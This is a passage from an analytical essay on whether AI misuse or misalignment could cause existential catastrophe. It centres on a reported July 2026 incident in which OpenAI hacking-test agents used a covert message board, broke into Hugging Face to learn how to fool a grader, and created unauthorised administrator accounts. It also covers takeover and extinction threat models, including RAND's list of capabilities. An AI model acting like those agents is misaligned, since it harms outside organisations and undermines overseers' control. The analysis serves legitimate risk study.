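A seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Dictatorships have usually ended when the ruler died, lost a war, or faced a revolt or a split among his supporters. AI could weaken several of these limits by watching for dissent, replacing supporters who might turn on the ruler, and enforcing his wishes after his death. But foreign states with comparable AI could still stop him from extending his rule. For a national coup to become existential, the resulting regime would have to take over all or nearly all of the world and then last indefinitely.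 That requires much stronger premises about military superiority and stability than the coup itself does.

Whether a permanent world dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what it means for humanity to control its future. If control by any one person is enough, the dictatorship would not count, because the dictator is human. It makes more sense to require that people in general have control, since billions of people with no say in their future would be in much the same position whether their ruler was a human or a machine.

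A coup could also make misalignment more dangerous. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to check what it was doing or to stop it if its goals differed from his. He could then lose power to the AI he had used to seize it. But misuse alone would not lead to this outcome, because the AI would also have to be misaligned.

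## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: harm without a misuser

The generality-and-misuse argument depends on someone having a bad purpose, such as a cult leader, a thief or a president. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it or wanted them to. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack.

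Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's report, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

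### What people asked for

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, no other method would count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without direct internet access. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

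People asked for hacking, but only of the test's own target programs. They did not ask the agents to cooperate, get onto the internet or enter another company's computers.

Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI did not intend this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks, the specified flaw cannot do what the agent needs. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed after they found a way to talk to each other.

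The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, where they could leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They reached the internet through the package store, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

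Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Most of the activity had already died down, because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

### An attack based on a mistake

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a grader that would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They therefore hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked.

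METR judges that the agents were mainly interested in the grader, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. METR's evidence favours its own reading, but only modestly. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, classify the motives, and did not have time to check the results carefully.

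OpenAI had never set up the grader the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found none that tried to alert a human. This evidence comes from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain why they acted.

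### Misalignment or accident?

Nobody intended the harm to Hugging Face, so it was not misuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report calls the behaviour *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common during the training of the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

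Other accounts put more weight on human error. Willison (2026) calls the attack "accidental" in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. In May, agents started leaving each other notes in the package store. On 27 June an alert led staff to an improvised message board there, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity took the store down. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

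The attack can fairly be described as both misalignment and an accident. Negligence helps explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. A better barrier would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have looked for a way through it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

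An early report by Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's later evidence contradicts the claim that the AI didn't know. The report also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits METR's findings.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration suggests an accident, since a model told to attack a practice target might attack a real one if the testers set up the test wrongly. But if a model could tell that its target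 was real and carried on, the breach was partly misalignment.

OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites for weaknesses that summer. In June they probed a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Associated Press linked the probing to OpenAI's decision in September to pause training. Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but it was still misalignment if the agents did it on their own initiative, and closer to an accident if a badly designed task led them to do it.

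### The argument from misaligned goals

OpenAI's agents took over computers to pass a test. The usual argument about misaligned AI is that far more capable systems would have reason to take power from humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides it into six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
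2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
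6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. If the premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to give 5%, and only about 68% to give 10%.

Carlsmith thinks agency makes this danger different from an ordinary technological disaster. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

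The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the third premise, because OpenAI had built a model that was useful for research and also seized access nobody meant it to have. It provides much less evidence about the fourth and fifth. The damage was far below $1 trillion, and the agents understood their situation so poorly that they attacked a company for information about a grader that didn't exist.

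Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, condenses the argument to three steps so that she can look for gaps in it:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they are, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it, quickly or gradually.

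Grace objects that "goal-directed" is vague and may change meaning between the first step and the second. The second step works best for a *utility maximiser*, a system that always takes the action that scores highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. For many such measures, it would try to control anything that could affect the result. The first step rests partly on goal-directed systems being useful, but a system can be useful while being much less extreme than that.

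She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, from a thermostat to a machine that rebuilds the house, buys research and creates a mining empire to control the temperature. Many useful systems could be closer to the thermostat. A robot that followed a huge number of if-then rules could keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do it, let alone seeking control of the world. And if extreme maximisers tend to cause trouble for their owners, customers have a reason to buy milder systems.

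A system's goals may also be short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the game accumulating money that would help them play better later.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that earlier work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. In one such version, Carlsmith tries not to rely on utility maximisation and requires only that a system make plans and understand how power would help it carry them out. Other defenders point to humans, who are not utility maximisers but have driven many species to extinction and conquered one another for land and resources. This is a good answer to the claim that only a perfect maximiser could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that every system able to plan will try to take control,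 since many people and states have conflicting goals and still live alongside each other.

OpenAI's agents had the kind of limited, short-term goal that Grace finds reassuring, yet in a few days they had gathered stolen credentials, broken into several systems and obtained administrator rights. About two-thirds of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified showed a broad interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure. Grace's objection still counts against the prediction that such systems would try to rule the world, because passing a test doesn't require that much power. But she also suggested that if she was right, AI systems might "rarely do anything shocking", and that now looks less likely.

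### What control of access leaves out

If the danger is bad people with capable AI, the natural remedy is to control who gets it. The July attack happened even though access to the main model involved was already very limited. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, for research, and there is no sign that any of them wished Hugging Face harm. In the N × a × s model, they would have added almost nothing to the risk.

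Anyone who estimates the risk from misuse alone leaves out systems that act unasked, and better vetting of users would do nothing about them.

Different measures would help, such as stronger isolation, closer monitoring and training that does not reward cheating. OpenAI reports that with the instructions and software from its Codex coding product, its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is a preliminary result from a company with a strong interest in showing that its products are safe. Even if it is right, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and METR found that a single agent had both posted the first working Hugging Face credentials and discovered the first way into its servers.

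Limits on access are still worth having against misaligned systems. A model that leaves the company may run where nobody monitors it, and its developer can no longer switch it off.

### Misuse without a competent villain

Agency also makes misuse easier. The novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial had to decide what to ask their AI models and notice when the answers were wrong, and they often failed at both. OpenAI's agents came up with their own questions. One coordinator divided the work into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. It also had some of those agents recruit volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' chances of passing.

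In this attack the machines supplied the agency that people can supply when a system is less capable, so a malicious person with a similar system might need to provide only the aim. In the hacking campaigns that outsiders ran with Claude in 2025, people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. OpenAI calls the July incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals and spies to build such groups on purpose.

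The agents could share what they found, which can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires three discoveries, and that each of 700 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making any particular one. If they all work alone, the chance that any agent makes all three is less than one in a million. If they share every discovery, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is about 50%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 13%. The real advantage is probably smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places.

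However, a would-be attacker would need a great deal of computing power to run tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI services just to analyse what had happened. This obstacle will probably shrink as computing gets cheaper.

The habits that made the agents dangerous to Hugging Face would also make them less reliable for someone trying to misuse them. Agents that fake a pass rather than report a failure might convince a terrorist that they had succeeded without producing a weapon. Their persistence would also help less with making a pathogen than with breaking into a computer, because laboratory experiments are slow to check.

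### No bid for lasting power

The agents' behaviour does not look like an attempt to take over. They were trying to pass the test, and their interest in Hugging Face fell partly because they had learned nothing useful about the grader from the attack. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. An agent seeking lasting power for itself would not do that, although one seeking power for the group might. The agents tried to deceive the automated grader, but METR found only rare and weak signs of plans to deceive people. One agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but left them alone, citing the ethical risk.

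On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package store. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. This is a small-scale example of what the argument from misaligned goals predicts, because extra access is useful for almost any goal, even passing a test. But an agent that gathers access to finish a task may have no reason to keep it afterwards, and Carlsmith's fifth premise requires people to lose power permanently.

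It is also hard to know how far the agents would have gone. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and many of them stopped before they could finish what they were doing. Their restraint is therefore only weak evidence about how more capable systems would behave with more time and bigger tasks.

### Did misuse come first?

The 2022 forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* predicted that people would use capable AI for serious harm before any system was strong enough to go wrong by itself. Whether the prediction was right depends on what counts as serious. People misused image generators as soon as they could, but AI systems had been gaming their tasks harmlessly for years by then.

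It is fairer to date both misuse and misalignment from the first break-in each caused at a real organisation. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025. Breaches by its own models began in April 2026, if those count as misalignment, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. Misuse came first, but by only seven to ten months, which is hardly "well before". Neither has yet caused a catastrophe, so we can't tell from the record which would do so first.

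Misuse is probably still much more common than harm without a misuser. One public database lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to mid-November. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some of METR's incidents may have harmed nobody and others may never have become public because they happened inside a company.

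For the most capable models, the order seems to have been reversed, with harm during the companies' own tests coming before misuse by criminals. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models through August 2026, yet Mythos 5 was one of the models that broke into outside organisations during its tests. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was never available to outsiders. The 2022 prediction assumed that each new system would soon spread from its developer to everyone else. In 2026 companies held back some of their strongest models, which delayed criminals' access, while the companies' own tests gave those models chances to do harm unasked. The longer a company keeps a model from criminals, the more likely the model is to first do serious harm during the company's own work.

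## RAND's study of extinction: from catastrophe to the end of humanity

None of the attacks or accidents so far comes close to a catastrophe, and humanity would usually be able to recover even from a catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI's generality and human misuse create an existential risk therefore has to explain why nobody would survive, or why the survivors would never recover.

A team at RAND, a research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the first possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too numerous,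 adaptable and widely spread for AI to pose such a threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors. They doubted that the usual probability forecasts help governments, so they worked through specific routes to extinction instead.

### Three routes to extinction

The routes were nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

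The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would be one of the worst events in history, but some people would probably survive.

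The finding on pathogens is less reassuring. The team could not tell whether they were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an attacker would have to reach them some other way.

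Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places even if AI sped it up. But the team concluded that someone who deliberately produced far more potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This was the study's best candidate for disproving its own hypothesis, but a doubtful one, because the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

The study found extinction implausible on all three routes unless someone or something deliberately tried to cause it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which harm was a side effect of passing a test, would not be enough. The ambition of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders would not be enough either, because they hoped to survive the war they wanted to start. The finding also conflicts with the paperclip story, in which humanity dies because a machine is pursuing something else, though RAND's team examined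 only three routes, none of which resembles it.

Killing the last survivors is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the 800,000 to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.5% of them, and they would tend to be the most remote and best prepared people.

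Suppose that 100 isolated communities are each large enough to rebuild the population, and that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying any one of them. If their fates are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 0.6%. It rises to 37% if the attacker's chance against each is 99%. The calculation fails if one cause, such as a planet too hot to live on, threatens every community at once. This is presumably why RAND's team worried more about the climate route than about nuclear war.

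The team acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everybody. Examining the methods separately therefore makes extinction look somewhat harder than it would be for such an attacker.

### What a misuser could supply

RAND's team identified four things that an AI system would need to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
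2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Without all four, Scientific American reports, the attempt would fail.

A person can easily supply the objective, but their access to the physical systems depends on who they are. A head of state may already command nuclear weapons and heavy industry, while a cult would have to buy or steal access to them. People can also deceive one another without AI's help. Aum hid its weapons programme from the police for years, although hiding preparations for a planetary disaster would be much harder.

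The fourth requirement is different because a nearly successful attack would kill the people who run the power stations and repair the computers, and perhaps the attacker too. RAND's team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down while isolated communities were still alive. To kill the survivors, AI would need capable robots and enough agency to direct them for a long time without human instructions. The growing range of tasks AI can do does not imply that it has anything close to these capabilities.

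The climate route may be an exception. The Sociable lists its minimum capabilities as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, but not the ability to operate after people are gone. The gases would stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer, so the damage might continue unaided. If so, a human group could in principle cause extinction with AI that had little agency. The group would still need the resources of a major industry and would have to avoid detection by inspectors. States are the most likely to have such resources, but they have little reason to want this result.

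Vermeer doesn't dismiss the danger. He thinks someone could plausibly build AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

### Survival without recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse as existential catastrophes. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. For each outcome, they require an argument that recovery would be impossible as well as that the harm would be great. A society that has not recovered after a century may still recover later. Two disasters with the same death toll can also have very different consequences if only one leaves knowledge and working institutions behind.

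The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND's focus on extinction misses the easier route of taking control first. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI system, or a group led by one, that gained control of humanity by forcing a similar surrender could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed.

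The example shows that control can take far less killing than extinction, but not that control would last. Foreign armies freed the Netherlands within five years. A conquered world would have no outside army to free it, but a conqueror would first have to defeat every country that might resist. Extinction would still require a ruler that chose it. One commenter defended RAND because it had deliberately limited its question to extinction. That defense is fair, but the narrow question also limits how reassuring RAND's answer can be.

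Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning alone over long periods, gaining access to real-world systems, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. RAND also lists several of these abilities among its requirements for extinction.

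Disempowerment could also happen gradually, with no war or pandemic, as people hand over more decisions and lose the means to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide existential risk into two branches. Let C be a specified disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, and let E be any of the three permanent outcomes. Q is the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

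P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10% chance of happening this century and that humanity has a 95% chance of recovering from it. The first branch contributes 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. Suppose also that if C doesn't happen, there is a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment by gradual means. The second branch contributes 90% × 1%, or 0.9%, so the total is 1.4%.

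With these numbers, halving the chance of the disaster would lower the total only to 1.2%. Raising the chance of recovery from 95% to 99% would lower it to 1.0%, even with the disaster just as likely. Someone concerned mainly with existential risk might therefore put more effort into food reserves and preserved knowledge than someone trying to prevent deaths in the next few decades.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, whatever the causes, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate Q. It shows how much the possibility of recovery can reduce existential risk. Even if misuse had a 29% chance of causing a disaster, as in the more alarming of the two opening calculations, a 99% chance of recovery would leave an existential risk from misuse of about 0.3%.

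### Would people stop it in time?

Sceptics often reply that people would have many chances to intervene before any of this happened. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. They reconstruct it from articles and interviews, roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after getting past several checkpoints.
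2. These include the decision to build it, its dependence on people for resources, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people can intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat.

The psychologist Steven Pinker says simply that anyone worried about a doomsday computer should not build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that until machines run the whole economy, a superintelligence would need people much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and so would have reason to preserve people. RAND's fourth requirement gives this argument some support.

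Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence offer little protection. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn or steal resources, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about stopping such a system before it is built, but developers would have to recognise the danger and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory paused after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt.

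Their case against the later checkpoints depends on their assumption about superintelligence. RAND's analysis suggests that some obstacles are physical, such as building factories and repairing power lines, and that intelligence alone can't overcome them. Someone misusing a weaker system would face these obstacles in full and would also have to contend with the police.

Events in 2026 give both sides some evidence about the earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's pauses in training show that a company can stop for a while without a general agreement. But noticing a problem is not the same as acting on it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test went on. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk himself,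 mostly from malicious use.)

Misuse creates a further difficulty because people do not make these decisions together. The person at a checkpoint may be the one misusing AI. For example, a ruler who wants AI to control his weapons will not refuse it access to them.

Multiple checkpoints also offer less protection if a single cause can disable them all. If each of five independent checkpoints has an 80% chance of stopping the threat, it gets past all of them only about 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that one cause, such as a race between two states, disables all five, the threat gets through at least 10% of the time. The argument shows that people could prevent an existential catastrophe, but how likely they are to do so depends on whether the checkpoints would fail together.

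### Can misuse end humanity on its own?

Others take existential risk seriously but doubt that misuse is its main source. They argue that misuse could cause extinction only if AI were extremely powerful, and that the AI's own conduct would then matter as much as its user's. If they are right, misuse alone can't establish existential risk.

RAND's list of requirements supports much of this. A system that could maintain itself, deceive governments and hunt down survivors after its user died would be dangerous even if the user had asked for something harmless, unless its developers had aligned it very well.

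Misuse still adds to the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a system is misaligned and ends humanity, and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that somebody uses it to do so. The total risk is 14.5%. Perfect alignment would reduce it to 5%, and perfect control over users would reduce it to 10%. Misuse could be the larger danger if alignment turns out to be easy, but if alignment turns out to be very hard, keeping malicious users away from the system will not prevent extinction.

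The objection is right, though, that rising generality and human malice do not together imply a system that can keep running after the people who maintain it are gone. The argument for existential risk therefore needs a separate premise about how powerful and independent AI will become. The argument that AI could let a few people rule permanently needs a similar premise.

Misuse of weaker AI might still lead to an existential catastrophe. If the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true and the recipe for catastrophe is simple enough, AI would only have to find it. Someone misusing AI might also cause a lesser disaster from which humanity never recovers. RAND's team warned that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and could face a high risk of extinction even if it was large enough to rebuild.

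The risk of extinction depends on how long the surviving population stays weak. If a natural disaster bad enough to wipe out the survivors happens on average once in 10,000 years, a recovery that takes 500 years carries about a 5% risk, and one that takes 5,000 years carries about 39%. Nobody knows how often such disasters happen or how long recovery would take. Humans survived in small, scattered groups for most of the species' history, which is some reason for optimism, but a war or a damaged climate might leave survivors in a harsher world than those early groups faced.

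Some precautions would help whether the attacker was a person or a machine. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. The Existential Risk Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible, partly because the study found serious risks of AI-related nuclear war that would not cause extinction.
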